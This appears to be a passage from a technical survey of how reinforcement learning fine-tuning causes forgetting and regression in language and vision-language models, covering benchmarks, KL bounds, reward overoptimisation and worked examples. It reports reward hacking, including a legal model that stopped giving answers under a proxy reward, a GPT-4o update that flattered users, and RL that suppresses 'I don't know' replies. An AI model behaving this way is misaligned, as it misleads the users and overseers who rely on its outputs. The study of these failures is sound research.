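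One objection to generalising from these experiments is that Qwen2.5 was probably already familiar with mathematics, chemistry and tool use. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* partly addresses this by training vision-language models on jigsaw puzzles, a task it describes as absent from existing pre-training data. SFT taught the models the puzzles quickly but caused severe forgetting, while RL taught them more slowly and preserved their earlier knowledge.

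The distance $-\ln p$ applies only to prompts in the RL set. For all other prompts, the view depends on the observed link between drift on the new task and forgetting on other tasks.

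## The view that RL on unfamiliar data erases skills the data leaves out

Most of the experiments in which models forgot little during RL used tasks that the models already partly knew, such as mathematics, general knowledge and standard questions about images. Some researchers think RL does much more harm when its prompts are unfamiliar and cover a narrow range of skills. On this view, the RL prompts leave out most of what the model can do, and the omitted skills decay.

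The argument starts from the fact that a model uses the same parameters for everything. Let $J_{\text{new}}$ be the average reward on the RL task, $J_{\text{old}}$ the average score on some older task, and $\alpha$ the step size. One small RL update changes the older score by about

$$\Delta J_{\text{old}} \approx \alpha\,\nabla J_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla J_{\text{new}}.$$

The dot product of the two tasks' gradients is positive when the change that helps the new task also helps the old one, and negative when the two conflict. Suppose an update makes the model slightly worse at translation. Later batches help repair the damage only if the training mixture includes translation. An unfamiliar task increases the risk because the model has to change more to learn it.

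### The alignment tax

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues (2022) described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is RL with a reward model built from people's preferences. People liked the new model's answers much better, but it scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop an alignment tax. Their RL prompts came mainly from users of OpenAI's API, who seldom asked questions like those in the benchmarks, so the losses fit the idea that omitted skills decay. Mixing pre-training text into the RL stage removed much of the loss, which also fits that idea.

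*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2023) found that higher reward in an open model with 3 billion parameters tended to come with lower scores on skills the model already had, such as reading comprehension and translation.

Neither result shows that the prompts caused the losses. RLHF also introduced a new reward, which could have caused them by itself. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, so their figures also include any losses from the instruction tuning that came before RLHF. Experiments that start from an instruction-tuned model and use verifiable rewards give a clearer test.

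### RL on less familiar tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests made RL look safer than it is. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, on datasets released two to seven years before the model. Its pre-training data may well have included those datasets or similar ones, and skills that pre-training covered so well may be hard to lose. The jigsaw experiment used only one task, though it was a less familiar one.

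Luo and colleagues therefore built a benchmark called MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning) from five datasets that came out between May and October 2025. The tasks are questions about medical images (MedBookVQA), shortest paths across a grid (Navigation), geometry (We-Math2.0), jigsaw puzzles (Puzzle) and financial charts (FinMME). Besides recent release dates, they looked for tasks on which the model scored low before training and gave the correct answers a low probability. To measure the latter, they fed each correct answer, $L$ tokens long, to a frozen copy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and computed

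$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A value of 0.1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 90%, and a value of 2.3 to 10%. The values were generally higher on MRCL than on Lai and colleagues' datasets. They are only a rough guide to familiarity, because a model can also assign low probability to an answer when the question is hard.

They then trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the five tasks in turn, without doing anything to preserve performance on earlier tasks. They used both GRPO and GSPO, a variant that clips the probability ratio of the whole response instead of each token's. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in percent, on each task.

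| Task, in training order | Before RL | GRPO: just after this task | GRPO: at the end | GSPO: just after this task | GSPO: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedBookVQA | 48.7 | 71.0 | 60.6 | 69.3 | 58.4 |
| Navigation | 20.8 | 46.1 | 15.3 | 85.9 | 43.2 |
| We-Math2.0 | 39.1 | 61.4 | 56.2 | 61.5 | 48.8 |
| Puzzle | 24.8 | 74.5 | 66.5 | 87.8 | 83.3 |
| FinMME | 39.0 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

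Between the end of each task's own training and the end of the sequence, accuracy averaged over the five tasks fell by 10.9 points with GRPO, 14.1 with GSPO and 22.5 with SFT. The other two model sizes gave similar results. RL still caused less forgetting than SFT, but far more than the 2.3 points that Lai and colleagues had found.

Most of this forgetting still leaves final scores above their levels before RL, so it isn't a regression in the strict sense. The exception is Navigation under GRPO, which ended 5.5 points below its starting level. Most of the damage came in the stage that trained on geometry, which cut accuracy on Navigation from 46.1% to 11.0%. The scoring makes such falls look steeper because an answer counts only if the whole path is right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60% of ten-step paths, while one that gets each step right 85% of the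 time completes about 20%.

Skills outside the sequence give clearer evidence of regression. Luo and colleagues tested the final models on a set of other image benchmarks, covering mathematics, charts, documents, counting and everyday photographs. These are the average scores:

| Qwen3-VL model | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO | After GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 50.1 | 35.0 | 43.9 | 46.2 |
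| 4 billion parameters | 59.5 | 44.9 | 53.1 | 50.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | 59.7 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 53.7 |

RL lowered every model's overall score by between 4 and 9 points. Scores on individual benchmarks changed much more, some up and some down. After GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 68.2% to 47.6% on questions about everyday scenes (RealworldQA) but rose from 56.9% to 65.1% on mathematics with pictures (MathVista).

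The comparison with SFT is confounded because the SFT models trained on bare answers, while the RL models reasoned step by step before answering. The comparison with the starting checkpoint is more important here, but it doesn't establish the cause. All the RL runs used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, and learning rate can account for a lot of forgetting. Luo and colleagues also used a newer model than Lai and colleagues, and different tasks. Unfamiliarity could plausibly explain the difference between their results, but showing this would require a comparison in which only the familiarity of the task changed.

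### Why drift on the old tasks matters

The proposed KL law estimates forgetting from drift on the new task's prompts, but Luo and colleagues prove a limit on forgetting that depends on drift on the old task's prompts. Their three-step proof shows why the choice of prompts matters.

Take one prompt $x$ from the old task. Let $P$ be the old model's distribution over responses and $Q$ the new model's. The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of responses. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the average reward is simply the probability of the set of correct responses, so it cannot change by more than this distance. For a reward $R$ whose values differ by at most $B$, the limit is $B$ times as large:

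$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[R]-\mathbb{E}_Q[R]\big| \le B\,D_{\text{TV}}(P,Q).$$

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then replaces total variation with KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

The last step is the chain rule. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the KL divergence between whole responses splits into one term per token:

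$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the old model, $\pi$ the new one and $H$ the maximum number of tokens. Write $\bar D$ for the average of these terms over tokens and over the old task's prompts, and $\eta$ for the average reward on that task. Because the square root is a concave function, taking the average inside it can only loosen the limit, which gives

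$$|\eta(\pi_0)-\eta(\pi)| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H\bar D}{2}}.$$

With a reward range of 1 and responses of 100 tokens, a per-token KL of 0.0002 limits the change to $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, or 10 points of accuracy. At a per-token KL of 0.02 the limit is 1, or 100 points, which rules out nothing because accuracy can't change by more than that. For a given per-token KL, the limit is looser for longer responses. Luo and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens, and at that length a limit of 10 points requires a per-token KL of about 0.00001.

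The bound will therefore rarely guarantee much about a reasoning model. A large KL also doesn't imply a loss, because a model can drift by rewording its answers without becoming less accurate. The bound limits improvements as well as losses. In the earlier example, where A rises from 60% to 90% of a model's answers, the KL from old to new is 0.31 nats, so the bound allows a change of up to 39 points. The actual change is 30 points, which is a gain if A is correct.

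The bound is more useful for showing where drift has to stay small, which is on the old task's prompts and along the responses that the old model would have written. The bound does not include drift on the new task. Drift on the two tasks may rise and fall together when the tasks are similar, but it does not have to. The usual KL penalty, like the KL law, covers only the new task's prompts.

### One training task and one collapsed skill

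Kumar and colleagues studied the simpler and more common case of training on a single new task. They trained each of the three Qwen3-VL models on Navigation, MedBookVQA or Puzzle for 600 steps, then compared ten scores on other image benchmarks with those from before RL.

They report the results as a worst-$k$ curve, so that gains on some benchmarks cannot hide losses on others. They sort the relative changes in score from worst to best, $\Delta_{(1)}\le\Delta_{(2)}\le\dots$, and average the first $k$:

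$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Delta_{(j)}.$$

Suppose five benchmarks change by −40%, −10%, 0%, +20% and +30%. The curve is −40% at $k=1$, −25% at $k=2$, −16.7% at $k=3$, −7.5% at $k=4$ and 0% at $k=5$, where it equals the ordinary average.

The next table shows both ends of the curve for GRPO with weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In each cell, the first number is the change on the worst benchmark, and the second is the average change over all ten, calculated from the scores Kumar and colleagues report.

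| Training task | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −40.5% / +0.4% | −1.2% / +8.5% | −15.0% / +3.1% |
| MedBookVQA | −31.4% / +3.3% | −25.0% / 0.0% | −8.1% / +11.1% |
| Puzzle | −24.8% / −0.7% | −25.8% / −4.6% | −28.5% / +2.6% |

In six of the nine runs, the score on one benchmark fell by about a quarter or more, yet the average score never fell by as much as 5%. In the Navigation run with the 2-billion-parameter model, the score on CountBenchQA, which tests counting objects in pictures, dropped from 82.5% to 49.1%, while scores on three of the four math and science benchmarks rose by about 15%.

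The worst of ten score changes will usually be negative even if the model hasn't changed, because each score contains random error. Given the error ranges that Kumar and colleagues report for the smallest model, a worst fall of around 10% would not be surprising. The 8.1% fall in the table may therefore be random error, but falls of 25% to 40% are too large to explain this way. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the smallest model's Navigation run with three random seeds, the average fall on CountBenchQA was 41.1%.

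Their most severe GRPO result came from training the smallest model on MedBookVQA without weight decay. Its CountBenchQA score fell from 82.5% to 26.9%, a relative drop of 67.4%. All ten scores fell in that run, by about 36% on average, so the damage was visible in the average.

The model from that run still wrote fluent, orderly reasoning, but the reasoning no longer matched the picture. Before RL, it counted three waterlilies in one image and gave their positions. Afterwards, it listed a fourth that wasn't there. When asked to count the chairs around a table, the original model found five, checked for hidden ones and arrived at six. The trained model answered eight and said all of them were visible.

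The problem also occurs outside the Qwen family. After GSPO training on MedBookVQA, the largest drop was 43.1% for InternVL3.5-1B and 48.0% for Gemma 4 E2B, two small vision-language models from other developers.

A toy experiment gives more direct evidence that omitted data is the cause. Kumar and colleagues trained a small network on the two datasets from Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, first on clothing and then, with GRPO, on digits. Its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. When they kept some of the clothing pictures in training and had the network match its original outputs on them, it retained 86.6% and still learned the digits. Matching its outputs on random inputs worked almost as well, which suggests that keeping the skill required a constraint to preserve the network's old behaviour, but not necessarily the old data.

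Shenfeld and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from these datasets. One difference is that their network had already learned some of the digit task during pre-training, while the network here began at 52.4%, about the level of guessing. This difference fits the view that unfamiliar tasks do more harm. It also fits the rival view that RL stays close to its starting model, because on that view, RL should change the model more when correct responses are rare at the start.

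The results from the larger models support this explanation less. Kumar and colleagues compared each model's initial accuracy above chance with how well it kept its other skills. The correlation was 0.395 over nine cases, which could easily arise by chance, though they call the relationship strong. The two larger models started Navigation at almost the same accuracy, 27.6% and 28.7%, but one then lost 1.2% on its worst benchmark and the other lost 15.0%. Training on MedBookVQA caused large losses in the two smaller models, even though all three models began well above chance on it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models can memorise its answers, whereas Navigation requires them to work out a path.

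Two features of the experiment may make the losses larger than a careful developer would see. Kumar and colleagues chose each method's settings only by score on the new task, without considering forgetting. Settings with slightly lower gains might have led to much smaller losses, as happens with SFT. Training on MedBookVQA also seems to have been unusually intense, using a small dataset of about 1,400 questions. GRPO raised the smallest model's score on that task to between 94.7% and 99.8%, depending on weight decay, whereas Luo and colleagues' model of the same size started from nearly the same score and reached 63.8% after 300 steps.

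### Released models before and after RL

Similar losses also appear outside experiments on forgetting, in models that developers have already released. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two Qwen2.5-VL models with versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. They used six benchmarks that mostly test other skills, including reading text in images, judging image quality and coping with distorted images. The reasoning versions generally scored below the models they came from. On VisOnlyQA, a test of pure visual perception, scores fell consistently for both Qwen models. Phan and colleagues also report losses in faithfulness.

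MiMo-VL-7B-RL was an exception and stayed close to its checkpoint from before RL. Its developers had combined several kinds of reward and task in the RL stage, well beyond mathematics. Phan and colleagues suspect that this breadth protected it, which is what the omitted-data view predicts. But the models differ in many other ways, and some of the Qwen versions were also trained with SFT on written-out reasoning, so RL may not have caused all of their losses.

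In their own experiment, Phan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on reasoning rewards alone. Its score on a perception task dropped by 7%, and the model fell behind its starting checkpoint after about 100 iterations. This is better evidence about RL than the released models provide, because the starting checkpoint is known and there was no SFT between it and the final model.

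Models can also lose some of their reasoning ability. On *MME-Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of logical reasoning with images, some models trained with rule-based rewards score below their base models, even though the training was meant to improve reasoning. The benchmark covers kinds of problems that mathematics datasets mostly leave out.

RL on broad data can also weaken a model's specialised skills. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) gives scores for a 32-billion-parameter text model after RL on reasoning, then after SFT, and finally after general RL on a wide range of tasks. Over the last two stages, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 83.8% to 81.4%, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 68.4% to 65.7%. General RL accounts for only 0.5 points of the first loss and 1.5 points of the second, and the rest occurred during SFT. The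 Qwen team suggests that training on more general tasks weakened the specialised skills, and it accepted the loss in return for a more versatile model.

This is prompt mismatch in the opposite direction, because difficult mathematics and programming make up a smaller share of the later data. The losses are small, however, and much smaller than the collapse in counting.

### Smaller losses in text-only models

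The Qwen3 figures agree with what Kumar and colleagues found when they repeated their experiment on text-only models. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models and a small Phi model on single tasks such as multiplication, medical terminology and extracting search queries. The largest relative fall on any other benchmark was 7.2%, when the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 46.1% to 42.8% on GSM8K after training on medical terminology. Some of that fall could be noise. The same model also kept its safety training, refusing 98.3% of harmful requests both before and after RL on GSM8K.

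In the multiplication run, the worst fall shrank from 2.4% after 1,920 steps to 0.9% after 5,376. This is particularly hard to explain if omitted skills decay, because longer training on a narrow task should then do more damage.

One possible reply is that these text tasks were too familiar. The model could do 74% of the multiplication problems before RL, and the models trained on medical terminology started at 25% and 40%. By contrast, the smallest vision-language model started at 3.5% on Navigation, so it had to learn the skill almost from nothing.

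Another possibility is that visual skills are more fragile than textual ones. When Kumar and colleagues protected only the weights of the vision encoder, which turns an image into tokens, the model forgot roughly as much as it did with no protection. They conclude that the damage lies in how the language model uses the visual tokens. This makes the forgetting harder to dismiss as a fault in a component that text-only models don't have, but it doesn't explain why text skills hold up so much better.

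Kumar and colleagues produced larger losses in text-only models by training them on tasks that contradicted skills they had already learned, instead of tasks that merely left those skills out. Training on arithmetic with redefined operators cut the GSM8K score from 25.5% to 13.8%. Training on multiple-choice questions whose answer was always "D" strongly biased the model towards "D" on MMLU.

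## The view that the reward causes the damage

Training on redefined arithmetic, or on questions whose answer was always "D", rewarded the model for answers that would normally be wrong. A third view is that the reward is also the main problem in ordinary RL. The model could get worse even if the RL prompts left nothing out, because the score favours the wrong responses.

A reward can make a model worse by being wrong, as when a reward model gives a bad response a high score. It can also measure one thing accurately, such as whether the final answer is correct, but leave out everything else that made the earlier model useful.

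### How RL amplifies a scoring error

A reward model may overrate only a few rare responses, but RL can make them common, because the KL-penalised optimum $\pi_\star$ multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling.

To see why this policy is the optimum, write $Z$ for the sum that rescales the probabilities to 1. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi_\star$ and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the KL-penalised objective $J(\pi)$ for a single prompt, the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel, leaving

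$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\star).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\star$, so $\pi_\star$ is the best policy.

The formula puts any error in the reward into an exponent. Suppose every response to a prompt deserves a score of 0, and the reward model gives 0 to all but one. That one has a starting probability of 0.001, and the reward model overrates it by 5. At $\beta = 0.5$, its share becomes

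$$\frac{0.001\,e^{10}}{0.001\,e^{10} + 0.999} \approx 0.96.$$

At $\beta = 2$, the multiplier is only $e^{2.5}\approx 12.2$, and the response's share of the probability is about 1.2%. That share reaches half when $\beta$ is about 0.72. Only the ratio of the error to $\beta$ matters, so an error of 0.5 at $\beta=0.05$ does as much harm as an error of 5 at $\beta=0.5$. On an ordinary test set, a mistake about one response in a thousand would hardly affect the reward model's measured accuracy.

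Training may never reach this optimum, because a response with a probability of 0.001 appears in only about 0.8% of groups of eight. But scoring errors tend to follow a pattern, so a reward model that overrates flattery will probably do so on many prompts. If flattering responses have a probability of 0.001, a run with 10,000 prompts and eight responses to each would include about 80 of them. If the other seven responses in a group have equal scores, GRPO gives the flattering one an advantage of +2.65 however small the error is, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

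### Why a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves

The reward model usually learns from people's comparisons of responses that the model wrote after SFT, but during RL it has to score other kinds of responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained a smaller one to imitate it. As RL on the smaller model's score moved the policy further from its starting point, that score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

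Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the problem to how developers fit the reward model. Let $\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta)$ be the loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs of responses sampled from policy $\pi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\pi}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

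where $y_w$ is the response that people preferred and $y_l$ the other one. With enough data, standard training finds the parameters $\theta_{\text{SFT}}$ that minimise this loss on pairs from the SFT model. After some RL the policy is $\pi_i$, and the trainer needs the parameters $\theta_i$ that minimise the loss on pairs from $\pi_i$. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta_{\text{SFT}}) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta_i),$$

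and the two sides are generally equal only at the first step. If a reward model could represent human preferences perfectly, the same parameters would be best everywhere, but real reward models can't. Collecting more comparisons from the SFT model doesn't help, because the estimate then settles ever more firmly on $\theta_{\text{SFT}}$, which is the wrong target. In statistical terms, the estimate is inconsistent.

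Fitting a straight line to a curve raises the same difficulty. Suppose the true quality of a summary is $4\ell-\ell^2$, where $\ell$ is its length in tens of words, and the reward model can learn only a straight line. Quality peaks at 20 words and returns to zero at 40. If the SFT model's summaries range evenly from 0 to 20 words, the best line rises by 2 points for every ten words. RL then makes the summaries longer, and the line keeps rising beyond 20 words while quality falls. The best line for summaries ranging evenly from 20 to 40 words would instead fall by 2 points for every ten words.

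New comparisons of the current policy's responses would solve the problem, but they cost time and money. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old pairs and give each one a weight that reflects how likely the current policy is to produce it:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair counts 1.5 times. In expectation, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on new ones. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess loss of a reward model fitted this way to $N$ pairs is at most

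$$W\left(4\mathfrak{R}_N + C\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\right).$$

Here $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$, which shrinks as $N$ grows, measures how flexible the reward model is. More data now brings the estimate closer to the right target.

The weight $W$ can become large enough for a few pairs to dominate the fit. If the policy makes every token of two 50-token responses 10% more probable, the weight of that pair is $1.1^{100}\approx 13{,}800$. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 13,800 into 1.01. They also retrain the reward model only once per 100,000 responses, and each time they reset the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy.

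They tested the method on summarising Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's response to the one in the dataset. "Ordinary RL" is PPO, except for the largest model, which was trained with GRPO.

| Model and task | After SFT | Ordinary RL | RL with corrected reward, three rounds |
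|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The result held when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 57.0% with ordinary RL and 70.4% with the corrected method.

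Ordinary RL still beat the SFT model, its starting checkpoint, in every row of the table. However much the uncorrected reward model hurt these policies, they did not regress in the strict sense.

It is also unclear how much the correction contributed. In a comparison on summaries with a single seed, PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method with three rounds won 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised the figure to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. This is awkward for the theory, because moving the reference lets the policy move further from the SFT model, where the original reward model should be less reliable, yet the gold score rose. Since the flattened weights are so close to 1, retraining the reward model with equal weights would help to show what the weighting adds.

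Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, keep the reward model up to date in another way. They feed it the policy's hidden states (the numbers inside the network as it processes a response) and retrain a small part of it at every step. The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points over the same RL algorithm without it. Retraining treats the highest-scoring response in each group as better than the lowest-scoring one, so the labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model wrongly ranks a flattering response first, retraining will reinforce the error, though the hidden states may make such errors less common.

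### Rewards that are wrong from the start

A policy can stay close to the SFT model and still get worse, so distance from that model is not the whole cause. Wahi (2026) shows this with small numerical examples in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. In one of them, a model has five possible outputs, and two different proxies stand in for the true reward.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
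|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A's worst errors are on outputs d and e, which are rare at first. Proxy B's worst error is on output a, which is worthless but already accounts for half of the responses.

The average true reward starts at 0.31. At $\beta = 0.2$, the optimum for proxy A is 0.95 nats from the start and has a true reward of 0.66. The optimum for proxy B is only 0.22 nats from the start, but the true reward falls to 0.20 while the proxy score rises from 0.75 to 0.86. Proxy A causes overoptimisation if the penalty is weak enough, and its true reward falls from 0.66 to 0.40 at $\beta = 0.05$.

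A KL limit still has some value here. Wahi uses Pinsker's inequality to bound how much the average gap between proxy and true reward can change within a given KL distance. But the bound does not limit the size of the initial gap, and even a small change can be harmful.

An error like proxy B's should be uncommon in a reward model trained on many comparisons, because output a would appear in those comparisons very often. It is more likely when someone writes the reward by hand, or when the raters share a bias.

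In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately created the first situation. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of legal citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response, and it did not check the answer. They then tested the model on 320 new questions from the same 16 tasks, so gaps in the training prompts can't explain the result.

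The model's accuracy on the test questions fell from 50.0%, which is what guessing would give, to 7.2%. During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero. The true reward reflected little of the drop in accuracy because wrong answers also became rarer. They fell from 40% to 3.7% of the test questions, so the average true reward on those questions fell only from 0.10 to 0.035.

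Most of the lost accuracy came from missing answers. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and the share of responses with a usable answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. By the end of training, responses used all 256 tokens, and many may have been cut off before the answer. A correct two-word response, "Answer: Yes", scored about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0.

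When the trained model answered, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. This is weak evidence that it kept its legal ability, because it gave only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it gave five answers and got one right. Sahoo and Shenk note that testing with a higher token limit would show whether the model had learned to avoid answering or was running out of tokens.

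Accuracy on the 84 questions fell early, from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45 of 476, while the logged KL rose only to 0.00725. The log probably gives an average per token, as is common, in which case a 150-token response would have moved by about 1.1 nats. If 0.00725 nats were the total, Pinsker's inequality would limit any change in accuracy on the same prompts to about 6 points. Some of the fall may also be noise. The study still supports the objection that distance is not the whole cause, because the reward ignored correctness from the first step.

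### User approval and the GPT-4o update

Biased human feedback seems to have contributed to the best-known failure of this kind in a released product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

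OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the RL stage combined several reward signals and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

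Combining rewards can have this effect quite suddenly. Suppose an agreeable response scores one point lower than a frank one on the main reward and two points higher on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on feedback, the agreeable response is 0.4 points behind overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points ahead. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised optimum divides the starting model's odds of giving the agreeable response rather than the frank one by about 55 in the first case and multiplies them by about 7 in the second. These weights are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.

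OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Users in small trials seemed to like the new version. The company gave more weight to those results than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trials tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so they partly repeated the signal the model had learned to maximise.

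The case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. The company called its explanation an early assessment. The comparison is also with the previous release of GPT-4o rather than with a checkpoint from just before RL.

### One set of prompts, three rewards

A small experiment shows the reward's effect more directly. It used GRPO to train three copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and a final answer between two tags. One copy was rewarded for using the tags, another for including the correct number anywhere in the response, and the third for both, with correctness weighted at 70%.

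| Reward | Used the tags: before / after | Correct: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 43.8% / 100.0% | 22.8% / 2.5% |
| Correct number only | 39.0% / 6.2% | 25.8% / 33.5% |
| Both | 39.0% / 83.8% | 25.8% / 32.5% |

The prompts can't explain why accuracy collapsed in the first run and rose in the other two. Each result comes from a single seed and 50 test problems, and the first run used different hardware. Even so, a drop from 22.8% to 2.5% is hard to attribute to chance.

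The size of the drop is surprising, because a reward that ignores correctness does not have to lower accuracy this much. The nearest policy that always uses the tags is the starting policy with the untagged responses removed. In a sample of 500 responses from the starting model, roughly a fifth of the tagged ones were correct, so that policy would have an accuracy of about 20%, but accuracy fell to 6.0% within the first 20 steps. Shenfeld and colleagues report that RL tends to find the nearest high-reward policy. It did not do so here, and the reward gave it no incentive to recover the lost accuracy.

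### How models stop admitting that they don't know

Even a reward for correct answers can discourage useful behaviour. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then gave the models questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a necessary fact missing, and told them in the prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP benchmark before RL and on 8% after. Refusals also fell in the other three models.

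Every training problem had an answer, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 2% chance of guessing correctly therefore receives an average reward of 0.02 for guessing and 0 for answering "I don't know," which gives it an incentive to guess.

Shi and colleagues changed this incentive by replacing a share of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which the reward was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability $u$ that a question is unanswerable, and a probability $p$ that it would get the question right if an answer exists. Refusing earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so refusing pays when

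$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

If 10% of the questions are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should refuse whenever its chance of answering correctly is below about 11%. If it can recognise suspicious questions, the probability $u$ that a question is unanswerable is higher for those, so it should refuse more of them.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the 10% of unanswerable problems. The first three rows give refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the rest give accuracy on ordinary mathematics.

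| Test | Standard RL | RL with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| UMWP (word problems) | 8% | 85% |
| SelfAware (factual questions) | 9% | 99% |
| Shi and colleagues' own test set | 2% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Minerva | 23% | 19% |
| AMC 2023 | 57% | 50% |

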